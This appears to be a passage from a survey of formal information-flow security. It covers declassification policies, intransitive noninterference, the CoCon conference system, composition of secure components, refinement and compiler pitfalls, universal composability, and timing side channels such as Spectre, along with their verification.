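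Sabelfeld and Myers also give an automatic check, which rejects any program that changes a variable before using it in a permitted release. They prove that every program that passes satisfies delimited release. The check also rejects some harmless programs. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd and then releases the result, even when the policy permits releasing the number in full.

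Delimited release can't express a policy such as "either of these two secrets, but not both". It also ignores how hard it is to compute one value from another. Systems often store a hash of a password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. If a policy permits publishing the hash, and no two passwords have the same hash, then two starting states that agree on the hash also agree on the password, so a program that publishes the password itself still satisfies the requirement. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that encryption has the same problem. To distinguish releasing the hash from releasing the password, a specification needs an attacker model that limits how long the attacker can compute.

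Robust declassification concerns who controls the release. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, define it by comparing a passive attacker, who only watches, with an active one, who can also change some of the data and code. A release is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. If an attacker can edit the salary records before the program computes the average, they can make the average reveal a chosen person's salary, so the release is not robust. If a trusted programmer wrote the program to overwrite the records and outsiders can only watch, the release is robust, although delimited release would reject it.

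Robustness is too strict for a cash machine, because whoever types the guess decides which fact about the PIN is released. Myers and colleagues allow for such cases with endorsement, an instruction that lets a programmer treat certain untrusted data as trusted. This weakens the guarantee, and Sabelfeld and Sands show that the relaxed version fails their fourth check, so a permitted release can hide another leak. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld argue that preventing such abuses requires combining several of the four kinds of control, and they combine control over what is released with control over where it is released.

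### One permitted route

Suppose a secret user may send messages to a public network only through an encryption program. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this rule. If the policy forbids the secret user to affect the network, even encrypted messages violate it, and if the policy lets the user affect the network, it also allows unencrypted messages.

Intransitive noninterference solves this by dropping the assumption that if A may affect B and B may affect C, then A may affect C. Haigh and Young developed it in the 1980s. Rushby adopted their definition in 1992 but argued that their theorem for proving it step by step was wrong and replaced the theorem. Like ordinary noninterference, the definition compares two runs, but it deletes fewer actions from the second. It keeps an action by the secret user if the encryption program acts later, because the action's effects could have reached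 the network by the permitted route, and deletes it otherwise. The output visible to the network must be the same in both runs.

The separation kernels that Zhao surveys need this kind of policy because compartments that could never communicate would be of little use. Their designers list the permitted information flows in a table. The security proof for the seL4 kernel also uses a form of intransitive noninterference.

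Van der Meyden (2007), in *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?*, argued that the definition in Rushby's report allows flows it was meant to stop. In his example, two secret users each have their own censor, and each censor may pass information to a public reader. Suppose the machine privately records which secret user acted first, and shows this to the reader after both censors have acted. The censors could not have worked out the order even by pooling what they knew, so the information reached the reader without passing through either of them. But each secret user's action is followed by an action from that user's censor, so the definition deletes neither user's action and the system satisfies it.

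In *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (2008), van der Meyden stated the principle that a person should know nothing about others beyond what the people who can affect that person would know if they pooled their information. He proposed a stricter definition, TA-security, under which an action can pass on only what the person acting could have known at the time. Rushby's conditions for step-by-step proofs turned out to match TA-security, so anyone who had used them had already ruled out actions that pass on more than this, even though the definition they were trying to satisfy permitted such actions.

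Other researchers extended the idea to policies that change over time, but two of their definitions have the same weakness, according to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016). The paper instead extends TA-security to such policies and finds several reasonable ways to do so.

Even the stricter definition restricts only the route that information takes, so a censor who passes along every secret unchanged satisfies it, as does an encryption program that doesn't encrypt. Somebody still has to specify what the intermediary may let through.

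### A conference system with a proved release policy

Academic conferences have complicated rules about who may know what. Authors submit papers, a programme committee reviews and discusses them, and the authors eventually see the reviews but not the discussion. An early version of HotCRP, a popular conference-management program, showed authors the committee's confidential comments. In *CoCon*, Popescu, Lammich and Hou (2021) describe another such system and prove that its core obeys a detailed policy on what information it may release.

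Controlling what people can learn requires more than controlling which documents they can open. Suppose members of a review committee cannot see the scores of their own papers, but the system lists all papers in order of average score. A member can then estimate their own paper's score from its place in the list, even if a rule prevents them from opening its reviews.

The policy uses a scheme called bounded deducibility, in which the writer of a specification chooses a group of observers, a kind of secret, a bound on what the observers may learn about the secret, and a trigger that lifts the bound. One rule for papers is that a group of users learns nothing about a paper beyond its last submitted version unless one of them becomes an author of it. Here the secret is the list of versions the authors uploaded, the bound is the last version, and the trigger is one of the users becoming an author.

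Suppose an author uploads a paper with an embarrassing mistake and then a corrected version. The bound allows observers to learn the corrected version. For every other list of uploads that ends in the same version, the system must have a possible run that contains those uploads and looks the same to the observers. One such list contains only the corrected version, so the observers can't tell whether the mistake existed. The bound applies to groups of observers of any size, so it holds even if they share everything they see.

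Popescu and colleagues wrote and proved ten rules of this kind for papers, reviews, discussions, decisions and the assignment of reviewers. Some rules needed care to write. Before a conference accepts submissions, for instance, everyone can work out that nobody has uploaded a paper yet, so the rules have to allow people to learn that. They also proved that nobody can forge a trigger, since limiting what outsiders learn doesn't help if outsiders can make themselves authors. The verification took three person-months.

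Two conferences used the system, one in 2015 with about 70 users and one in 2016 with about 110. At the second, a committee member, Andrew Tolmach, noticed that he could see information he shouldn't. The fault was in the unproved web software around the core. Under heavy traffic, that software could mistake one user's login token for another's. The bug took three and a half days to fix, partly because the developers at first doubted that it existed. Tolmach called the episode an illustration of "the perils of overselling (even to oneself) the benefits of verification".

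The definition also has limits. It requires that there be another explanation for what the observers saw, but the explanation need not be likely. Observers who know from elsewhere how authors usually behave may be able to rule out most of the alternatives. Popescu and colleagues suggest that dealing with this would require analyzing probabilities. The proofs also ignore how long the system takes to reply.

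### Choosing the exceptions

Most of the decisions in the conference system's policy are about its bounds and triggers. A specification that let nobody learn anything about a paper would be shorter, but no conference could use it. Myers and colleagues doubt that people can usually write such policies down precisely, let alone prove that systems obey them, and recommend enforcing important parts of the policy instead. CoCon shows that both can be done for a system with 45 kinds of user action where it is already settled who should know what.

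A proof can confirm that a program releases only the permitted information, but that information can still reveal too much. If Ann and Ben are the only two employees, Ann can work out Ben's salary from the average and her own. Or suppose ten employees earn 40,000 on average, and the average rises to 41,000 when an eleventh joins. Anyone can then work out that the newcomer earns 51,000. The program that published these averages satisfied delimited release each time.

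Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions, but left it out because people decide the reasons for a release before they write any code. In CoCon, every committee member can read a paper once the reviewers start choosing what to review, so a member who later declares a conflict of interest, perhaps as a rival of the authors, could already have read it. Popescu and colleagues mention this because it prevented them from proving a stronger rule. The rule they proved allows it, and a conference's organizers have to decide whether they should allow it too.

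## Do guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the network?

The proofs about CoCon, the conference system, concern a single program. An office network may have thousands of machines running software from hundreds of suppliers, and nobody could prove anything about all of it at once. The obvious alternative is to prove each machine secure separately, but this guarantees that the network is secure only for some kinds of requirement. It works for a rule such as "no server sends a file to anyone but its owner", because if every server obeys the rule in every run, so do all the servers together. It can fail for requirements that compare runs, such as noninterference.

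### Two secure machines that leak together

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for deterministic machines, which always reply in the same way to the same sequence of actions. Networks aren't deterministic, because messages can arrive in different orders, so researchers looked for definitions that allow several possible outcomes. One of them, deducibility security, requires that nothing the public user sees rules out any sequence of secret inputs. Another is Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference. As McLean (1994) states it in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, it requires roughly that for any two runs of the system, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public inputs and outputs of the second. A public user who sees those inputs and outputs then can't tell which secret inputs went with them.

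McCullough discovered that two systems can each satisfy this definition and yet leak when connected. The simplest example of such a failure uses deducibility security and appears in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote.

Machine A receives secret messages and also sends some of its own at unpredictable moments. At some point it sends the public message "stop", then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the secret messages that came in, because whatever they were, A could have sent one more or one fewer of its own, so either announcement is always possible. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

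Suppose A sends its secret messages and its "stop" to B, and B sends its secret messages to A. Let *s* be the number of secret messages that pass between them, and let *a* and *b* be the numbers that reach A and B from outside. A announces whether *s* + *a* is odd or even, and B announces whether *s* + *b* is. Nobody outside can predict *s*, so each announcement is uninformative by itself. But *s* is the same in both, so the announcements differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. A secret user can therefore send a bit to the public user by sending no messages, so that the announcements match, or one, so that they differ.

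McLean shows that connecting machines can create a leak even if neither machine leaked at all before. In McCullough's example, a public user can ask each of two machines to cancel its work, and a machine with no secret job in progress may reply "nothing to cancel". Suppose each machine works so fast that, by itself, it is never busy when the request comes, and it gives this reply at random half the time. Neither machine then reveals anything. But when someone connects them in a loop, a secret job circulates between them, so one of them is always busy and they never both reply "nothing to cancel". If there is no secret job, both give that reply a quarter of the time. According to McLean, this leaks about a sixth of a bit per use.

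The loop causes the trouble. McLean proves that generalized noninterference still holds when one machine feeds another and gets nothing back. Zakinthinos and Lee prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when machines are connected without feedback, and they give a method for connecting machines safely with feedback. McLean explains that definitions of this kind require certain runs to exist, so that the public user always has another possible explanation for what happened. In a loop, each machine must be able to accept what the other sends at every step. This rules out many runs, which may include the ones that provide the other explanations. Almost every real network has loops, because a machine that sends a request usually expects a reply.

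Widely known programming tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner have a similar weakness. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs that satisfy the condition these tools enforce can be insecure when they run side by side. Even running one program after another can cause a leak. *Theory Counterexamples*, part of a machine-checked proof, points out that the second program cannot start until the first has finished. Anything that affects whether the first finishes therefore affects everything the second does.

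### Conditions that survive connection

McCullough's solution was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. If a secret message reaches machine B immediately before "stop", B has no time to hide it by sending a message of its own. The secret message followed by "stop" therefore has a different effect from "stop" alone. Restrictiveness forbids this. Like the unwinding proofs for noninterference, it uses a relation between states that look the same to the public user, and it has three conditions:

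1. The machine accepts every input in every state.
2. If two states look the same and receive inputs with the same public part, the states that follow look the same.
3. If the machine can produce an output in one state, then in any state that looks the same it can produce outputs with the same public part, and again reach a state that looks the same.

To see why connecting machines preserves this property, imagine two copies of a network that look the same to the public user, and suppose machine A in the first copy sends something to machine B. By the third condition, A in the second copy can send something with the same public part. By the second condition, the two copies of B still look the same after receiving it. The argument works for every message, however many loops the network has. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents the result, and Brackin and colleagues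 conclude from it that a network is secure if each part either is restrictive or handles only one level of secrecy, receiving nothing from above that level and sending nothing below it. The single-level parts need no proof of their own and can even contain Trojan horses.

So guarantees for the parts can add up to a guarantee for the network, but restrictiveness excludes some reasonable machines. A machine must not depend on later random activity to hide a secret it has just received, and it must not refuse an input, because a refusal reveals something about its state. Since real machines have limited memory, they must therefore sometimes discard messages without telling the sender. If secret traffic can fill the memory and cause the machine to discard public messages, the public user may notice, much as with the shared disk.

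McLean proposes a simpler condition, separability, which also holds when the parts are connected in loops. It requires the secret inputs and outputs of any run to be compatible with the public inputs and outputs of any other run. This rules out all influence from the public side on the secret side, even though such influence reveals no secrets. For example, McLean notes that the system could not send a secret user a log of what public users do. Many organizations keep such logs to detect intruders.

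### How an implementation can leak what its specification protects

A guarantee can also disappear when programmers turn a specification into a program. As Clarkson and Schneider pointed out, refinement can break a hyperproperty. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how a dishonest programmer could exploit this and still deliver a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification.

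One simple specification describes an operation that returns either "true" or "false". A programmer could implement it with a program that stores a private key as a number. Each call returns the number's last bit, with 1 as "true" and 0 as "false", and then removes that bit. The specification allows either answer on every call, so this program satisfies it. But anyone who calls the operation 256 times learns a 256-bit key.

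A second example is a login manager that stores passwords, which only the login operation is supposed to use. Another operation lists the accounts. The specification describes the accounts as a set, so the program may list them in any order. The dishonest programmer lists them in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a certain guess in the alphabet, and in descending order otherwise. By changing the guess between calls, an accomplice can halve the number of possible passwords each time. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, so the accomplice needs at most 38 calls to find it.

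Jaeger and Hardin also found a problem with operations that have preconditions. Their specification defines how a file system should respond to a request to read a file, provided the file exists. The verified program's proof must show that this condition holds whenever the program calls the operation, but software outside the proof may call it too. If that software requests a file that doesn't exist, the specification permits any behavior. In their example, the operation then creates a new file containing a secret and gives an accomplice permission to read it.

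In *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, Paulson (1997) analyzes a protocol that gives secret keys to people in a chain. Suppose Alice contacts Bob, and Bob contacts Carol. A server, which already shares a long-term key with each of them, creates one new key for Alice and Bob and another for Bob and Carol, and sends these keys out in encrypted certificates. Paulson proved that if Alice and Bob are honest, nobody else except the server can learn their key, even if other people in the chain are working for the attacker.

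The proof treats encryption as an indivisible operation that only someone with the right key can undo. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, says the advantage of working at this level is never having to think about "nasty low-level things like bits". But the original design encrypted keys with XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing a string with the same key twice restores the original string.

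Let *K*ₐ be the key for Alice and Bob, *K*꜀ the key for Bob and Carol, and *H* a scrambled value that the server computes from Bob's long-term key and a random number he supplied. According to *Incorrect Implementation*, the server sent Bob *K*ₐ ⊕ *H* and *K*꜀ ⊕ *H*, where ⊕ means XOR. Both travelled over the open network, so anyone could combine them:

(*K*ₐ ⊕ *H*) ⊕ (*K*꜀ ⊕ *H*) = *K*ₐ ⊕ *K*꜀.

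Carol knows *K*꜀, so one more XOR gives her *K*ₐ, the key that, according to the theorem, she could not learn. Ryan and Schneider published the attack in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol. A cautionary tale* (1998).

*The Modelling and Analysis of Security Protocols*, a textbook, calls Paulson's analysis perfectly valid. His model left out the attack because it had no rule by which two encrypted messages could cancel. Later researchers added such rules to their models, as Dreier, Hirschi and colleagues did for XOR in *Verification of Stateful Cryptographic Protocols with Exclusive OR*. But other ways of encrypting have their own algebra, and someone has to decide which parts of it an attacker could use.

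### Keeping secrets through refinement

One remedy is to leave the programmer no choice about anything the public user can see. Basin calls this observational determinism, and it is one of the stricter requirements that refinement preserves. The login manager would have to list accounts in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, so the order could no longer depend on the password.

Jaeger and Hardin think it's impractical to specify everything so completely. They tried a milder rule, that the list must depend only on the set of accounts. But the dishonest programmer could then reveal something about the password by waiting either 10 or 20 units of time before replying, because the specification didn't mention time. Requiring deterministic replies is also awkward on a network, where replies vary for harmless reasons. Good encryption needs randomness, since otherwise an eavesdropper could tell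 when someone sends the same message twice.

The same problem arises with compilers, which translate programs into machine code. A correct compiler preserves a program's results but may still weaken its security. For instance, a programmer might overwrite a key in memory after using it, and the compiler might delete that step because the program never reads that memory again.

Researchers have therefore tried to define what a secure compiler would have to preserve. One proposal, full abstraction, requires that some surrounding machine code can distinguish two compiled programs if and only if some surrounding code in the original language can distinguish the originals. Barthe reports that Marco Patrignani and Deepak Garg found a fully abstract compiler that fails to preserve confidentiality, even though full abstraction seems well suited to protecting it.

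For example, suppose every program receives a secret from one user and a public input from another. In the original language, the public input is either 0 or 1, but in machine code it can be any number. The compiler adds an instruction to every program that prints the secret if the public input is 2. Two programs that behaved identically before compilation still do afterward, because both have the same leak. The compiler is therefore fully abstract, even though it breaks every program's confidentiality.

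Patrignani and Garg proposed a stronger criterion, trace-preserving compilation, which covers every hyperproperty that a finite set of finite runs can refute. Noninterference is usually one of these. Other researchers have proved that particular compilers preserve particular properties. Barthe cites proofs that Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code, and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, preserve a common defence against timing attacks. Such a proof covers only the properties chosen for it, so whoever chooses them also has to know what an attacker could observe.

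### Universal composability

Cryptographers also faced the problem of composition, since people run many protocols at once on the same network. In 2001 Ran Canetti proposed a framework called universal composability. It defines security by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary service that does the same job perfectly, rather than by listing security requirements.

For a protocol that sends private messages, the ideal service is a trusted go-between. Alice hands it a message for Bob, it tells the attacker that Alice has sent Bob a message of a certain length, and it delivers the message when the attacker allows. In the real protocol, which has no go-between, Alice encrypts her message and sends it over a network that the attacker controls.

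Proving the protocol secure requires a simulator, an imaginary program that works with the ideal service and is meant to convince the attacker that the real protocol is running. The simulator has only the information that the service gives attackers. If the service reports a message of 200 characters, the simulator might encrypt 200 zeros and present the result as Alice's message. If the fake is convincing, the attacker can learn only the length of the message from the real encrypted version, because the simulator had no other information about it.

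An outside observer, called the environment, judges whether the fake is convincing. It chooses everyone's messages, sees what everyone receives, and can talk to the attacker throughout. At the end it guesses which of the two worlds it is in. The protocol is secure if, for every feasible attacker, there is a simulator such that for every feasible environment

|Pr(environment guesses "real" in the real world) − Pr(environment guesses "real" in the ideal world)| ≤ *ε*,

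where *ε* is a tiny number.

The composition theorem then lets designers build on the ideal service. They prove that a larger system, such as a payment system, is secure when it uses the ideal service. They can then replace the ideal service with the real protocol, and the system remains secure. Suppose some environment could detect the replacement. Combined with the rest of the payment system, it would form an environment that can tell the protocol from the ideal service, but the proof for the protocol has already ruled out every such environment. Loops cause no difficulty, because the environment can already send any reply at any time.

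If a system uses the protocol many times, one can replace the copies in turn and add up the errors. With a billion copies and *ε* = 2⁻⁸⁰ for each, the total is about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion. Researchers have also machine-checked universal composability proofs in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography.

Somebody still has to specify the ideal service, including everything it reveals to the attacker. If the designer omits message length from this, the simulator has no way to determine how many zeros to encrypt and the proof fails, unless the protocol makes all messages equally long. The framework therefore catches some omissions, but not an ideal service that leaks too much. If the ideal service gives the attacker the whole message, a protocol that sends everything unencrypted meets the specification, and the composition theorem applies to it as well.

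The framework also has conditions. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two people can't build even a digital version of a sealed envelope in it without some trusted set-up, such as a random string that both know nobody has tampered with. The basic form of the theorem also applies only when different protocols don't share secrets such as keys.

Two protocols that are each secure with their own key can fail when they share one. Suppose Alice and Bob use the same key for two protocols. In the first, Alice sends Bob encrypted messages. In the second, Bob proves who he is by decrypting an encrypted random number and sending back the result, which only someone with the key could do. An attacker can record one of Alice's encrypted messages and send it to Bob as if it were an encrypted random number. Bob then decrypts it and returns Alice's message in plain text.

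Using a separate key for each protocol prevents this attack. Canetti and Tal Rabin later extended the theorem to some cases where protocols share secrets. In those cases, it is not enough to prove each protocol secure on its own; one must also prove that the shared part behaves like separate copies.

### What each connection would have to guarantee

A network of 5,000 machines has about 12.5 million pairs of machines, and checking every pair would not rule out leaks that need three. With a property that survives connection, one can instead check each machine once, or each type of machine if many are identical. To make this possible, the specification of every interface would have to cover:

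- Every message that can cross it, including refusals and error messages, with a statement of who may learn from the message and who may influence it.
- The machine's response to every possible input. Otherwise a neighbour that breaks a precondition could trigger behaviour that nobody specified, as in Jaeger and Hardin's file system.
- Everything that outsiders may observe, such as the lengths and times of messages.
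- Every key, password, disk or other resource that the machine shares with others, including machines it never communicates with directly.

The permitted leaks also have to be acceptable in combination. If every machine is allowed to reveal the length and time of each message, an observer of the whole network can follow a large file from one machine to the next and work out who is working with whom. The composition theorem doesn't rule this out, because each ideal service permits part of the leak.

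Machines also depend on each other in circles. The file server's proof may assume that the login server identifies people correctly, while the login server's proof assumes that the file server protects its list of users. For requirements on single runs, one can often avoid circular reasoning by showing that if both machines have behaved correctly so far, each will behave correctly at the next step. McLean points out that the standard theorem for combining specifications in this way, by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, does not apply to confidentiality requirements such as generalized noninterference. For those, the proof needs a property that already allows for loops, such as restrictiveness.

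In a network of this size, attackers will probably control some machine eventually, so each guarantee should hold even if a neighbour misbehaves. Barthe describes compilers with a proof that, if attackers take over some components of a program, the rest are at least as secure after compilation as they were in the original language. Universal composability also allows for compromised machines, but the definition of the ideal service has to specify what the attacker gains from each one. That includes at least everything the machine could legitimately read, which for an administrator's computer may be most of the network.

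## What can an attacker observe that the model of the machine leaves out?

Most of the proofs described so far ignore how long a computer takes to reply, and attackers can exploit this. Suppose a login program compares a guessed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It then takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 26 tries for each letter, so they can find a password of eight lower-case letters in at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

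Proofs about programs leave out time because they usually take their model of the machine from the processor's instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to memory and registers. This definition deliberately omits speed so that manufacturers can build faster chips that run the same programs. The model works well for proving functional correctness, since most programs should give the same results on slow and fast chips. But as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out, the seL4 kernel's verification does not model time, so it cannot support any claim about timing leaks.

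Adding the missing times to the model would be difficult. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) states that manufacturers don't publish their designs in enough detail to guarantee security. A future chip could also leak information in new ways while following its instruction set exactly.

### How a cache gives away a secret

A cache is a small memory that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from it takes a few clock cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Reineke describes a program that reads memory at a secret position and then at a position the attacker chooses. Caches store data in blocks, so the second read is fast only if both positions are in the same block. If blocks are 32 bytes long, an attacker who tries many positions and times the program may learn all of the secret position except its last five bits, which only give the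 location within the block.

Researchers call it a side channel when a program leaks information by accident. Some attackers only need to measure how long a whole program takes to run, which they can sometimes do over a network. Others run their own program on the same processor as the victim's, as cloud customers often do, and time their own program's memory reads to find out which parts of the cache the victim has used.

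The same program can be safe on one chip and leak on another. For example, some processors multiply faster when one of the numbers is zero, so the time a multiplication takes can reveal whether a secret is zero.

### Spectre

In January 2018, researchers announced an attack called Spectre, which uses the cache to reveal data that a correct program never reads. The program might contain these two steps, where *A* is a list with *size* entries, *B* is a large table and the attacker chooses *y*:

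1. Check that *y* is less than *size*. If not, stop.
2. Read entry *y* of *A*, multiply it by 512, and read *B* at that position.

If *size* isn't in the cache, the processor may wait hundreds of cycles to find out whether *y* passes the check. To save time, it guesses that *y* will pass and carries out step 2 in advance, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor undoes the results, and the registers and memory look as if step 2 had never happened.

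However, the processor doesn't undo the changes to the cache. Suppose the attacker picks a *y* far beyond the end of *A*, where memory holds a secret byte with the value 65. The processor reads the 65 and then reads *B* at position 33,280, which is 65 × 512. The attacker can later time reads at each of the 256 possible positions in *B*. The read at 33,280 is fast, so the secret byte is 65.

Spectre exploited caches and speculative execution, which were missing from the models of kernels already proved to control information flow. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, uses seL4 as an example of an "unknown unknown" and writes that Spectre violated its confidentiality guarantee. That fairly describes what many people thought had been guaranteed, but the theorem remained true. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), seL4's information-flow proofs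 explicitly exclude timing channels. The developers therefore knew about the gap in general, even though this way of exploiting it was new.

### The constant-time rule

Cryptographers were defending against timing attacks years before Spectre. Their usual defence, constant-time programming, relies on a leakage model, which lists what each step of a program reveals. In the version Barthe describes, a branch (a choice between two paths) reveals the condition it tested, and a memory access reveals its address. In some versions, arithmetic instructions whose speed varies also reveal the numbers they work on, or the size of those numbers.

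Let leak(*M*) be the sequence of everything a program reveals in this way when it starts in state *M*. The program is constant-time if, for any two starting states *M* and *M′*,

if public(*M*) = public(*M′*), then leak(*M*) = leak(*M′*).

This rule is noninterference with the leaks treated as public output. A constant-time program's running time may still vary, as long as it depends only on public data. The login program breaks the rule because it branches on letters of the password. A programmer could fix this by always comparing all eight letters and combining the results, so that only the final yes or no depends on the password.

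One can prove that a program is constant-time without a model of the cache, and so without knowing how large the cache is or how it chooses what to discard. If two runs access the same addresses in the same order, a cache that starts in the same state and responds only to addresses will behave identically in both. A tool called ct-verif proves programs constant-time by self-composition, which means checking two copies of the program side by side.

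But the rule assumes that a processor executes only the instructions the program calls for. The Spectre example obeys the rule, because the program stops before reading anything whenever *y* is too large. People who had proved their cryptographic code constant-time had therefore relied on a false assumption about the hardware.

### Speculative noninterference

To include the processor's guesses in the mathematics, Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, defined speculative noninterference. Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, give an extended version. Let normal(*M*) be the sequence of branches and addresses that a program reveals on a processor that never guesses, and let guessing(*M*) be the sequence it reveals on one that does, including steps that the processor later undoes. The requirement is

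if public(*M*) = public(*M′*) and normal(*M*) = normal(*M′*), then guessing(*M*) = guessing(*M′*).

The formula requires that guessing reveal nothing the program doesn't already reveal without it. It has the same form as delimited release, where the permitted release is whatever the program leaks without guessing. A program that leaks a password without guessing can therefore satisfy the formula, so cryptographic code must also satisfy the constant-time rule.

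Suppose two starting states in the Spectre example differ only in the byte beyond the end of *A*, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. If the processor doesn't guess, the program stops at the check in both states and reveals the same thing. If the processor guesses, the program reads *B* at position 0 in one state and position 512 in the other, which violates the requirement.

The result could depend on how the processor guesses, which manufacturers often keep secret. Fabian and colleagues therefore model a processor that guesses wrong at every branch, follows the wrong path for a limited number of steps, then goes back and takes the right one. Always guessing wrong is not quite the worst case, because a correct guess at a second branch can sometimes let the processor reach a leak before it runs out of steps. So they don't count steps spent on the second wrong path against the limit for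 the first. They prove that a program is secure in this model exactly when it is secure for every possible way of guessing, up to the chosen limit on steps.

The tool Spectector can also check defences. The Clang compiler can add an instruction that replaces the second address with a fixed one whenever *y* is too large. Spectector proves that this makes the example secure.

Processors guess about more than branches. They may guess that a recent write to memory doesn't affect the next read, and so use an old value. Fabian and colleagues give a program that leaks only if the processor makes this mistake and also guesses a branch wrongly, so checking for each kind of guess separately misses the leak. Their model covers five kinds of guess and 18 combinations of them. Some kinds are hard to anticipate. For example, researchers discovered that certain Intel chips, when dividing a 128-bit number,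 guess that its upper half is zero.

### Leakage contracts

A leakage contract defines what a processor may reveal when it runs a program. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for writing contracts that cover speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. Programmers can use a contract without studying the chip, and designers can use it as a specification the chip must meet.

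Reineke gives the example of a small processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. A contract stating that each division reveals its divisor would be safe but would overstate the leak, since the attacker learns only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A more precise contract would state just that. A contract that listed only the number being divided as leaked would be wrong, because dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different amounts of time.

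To define this exactly, let contract(*M*) be the sequence of leaks that the contract permits from starting state *M*, and let observed(*M*) be what the attacker sees, such as the cycles in which instructions finish. The processor satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states whose caches and other hidden parts are the same,

if contract(*M*) = contract(*M′*), then observed(*M*) = observed(*M′*).

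Now suppose someone proves that a program's permitted leaks don't depend on its secrets. Two runs that differ only in their secrets then have the same permitted leaks, so they look the same to the attacker. Together, the proofs about the program and the chip guarantee that the program doesn't reveal its secrets when it runs on that chip.

Researchers have completed the hardware half of the proof for several small open-source processors, including Ibex. The method in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) also works for a simple processor that executes instructions out of order. *Granite* (2026) describes how to build such proofs in modules. But Reineke reports that current techniques don't scale to complex commercial chips, whose designs are also secret.

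ARM and Intel promise that certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, if the programmer switches on a special mode. But the promises don't rule out timing variations caused by the processor's guessing, and nobody has yet worked out how to write them precisely as leakage contracts. Researchers can still test commercial chips from outside by running a program twice, with inputs that a contract treats as indistinguishable, and looking for a difference that an attacker could observe. This has revealed several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

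### Time protection in operating systems

The constant-time rule only helps programs whose authors follow it. An operating system could instead try to prevent leaks between all the programs it isolates, however they were written. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* calls this time protection, by analogy with memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's memory.

The kernel divides shared caches between programs, and resets whatever it cannot divide when it switches from one program to the next. Resetting can take longer if the previous program used the cache heavily, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. Researchers built this into an experimental version of seL4. That version gives separate programs their own copies of the kernel, because programs can also leak information through the kernel's use of the cache.

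A proof can rule out timing leaks without specifying exactly how long each instruction takes. It can treat the time as an unknown function of the hardware's state and show that no part of that state depends on another program's secrets. This requires a separate contract for the hardware, guaranteeing that the kernel can divide or reset everything that affects timing. If the manufacturer provides no way to reset some hidden store inside the processor, the kernel cannot protect programs from leaks through it.

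The proofs are less advanced than the experimental kernel. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) tries to build on seL4's existing information-flow proofs, which cover a version of the kernel that gives each group of programs a fixed slice of time in strict rotation. It therefore uses the same schedule instead of the experimental kernel's more flexible one. The work is a step towards a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks.

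### Sancus, a processor with a security proof

*Wait a Cycle* (Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck, 2025) reports that security analyses of small devices commonly dismiss side channels, on the assumption that simple processors are less prone to timing variations. Sancus, a research processor for small networked devices, is an exception. It keeps trusted code and data in a sealed area of memory called an enclave, which is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls all the other software.

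An attacker can still interrupt an enclave at a chosen moment. The processor finishes its current instruction before it responds, so the delay may reveal which instruction was running, and therefore which branch the enclave took. In 2020 a team that included Matteo Busi published a modified design that pads the delay to a fixed length, along with a proof that attackers who can't tell two enclaves apart without interrupts can't do so with interrupts either.

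Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the proof's model with the actual design by hand and found seven mismatches. For example, in the model no instruction takes more than six cycles, but one in the actual design takes seven, which defeats the padding.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) automated the search with a tool called ALVIE. ALVIE tries sequences of actions by the attacker and the enclave on a simulator that is generated from the processor's real design files and accurate to the clock cycle. It records the results and learns a model, in the form of a state machine, that predicts them. It then tests the model on random sequences and corrects it if a prediction fails.

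ALVIE learns four machines, one for each combination of a secret (0 or 1) and an attacker (with or without interrupts). The test enclave runs a command and a one-cycle instruction that does nothing, in an order that depends on the secret, and either order takes the same total time. If the two machines for the attacker without interrupts match but the two for the attacker with interrupts differ, the tool has found an attack and can produce a program that carries it out.

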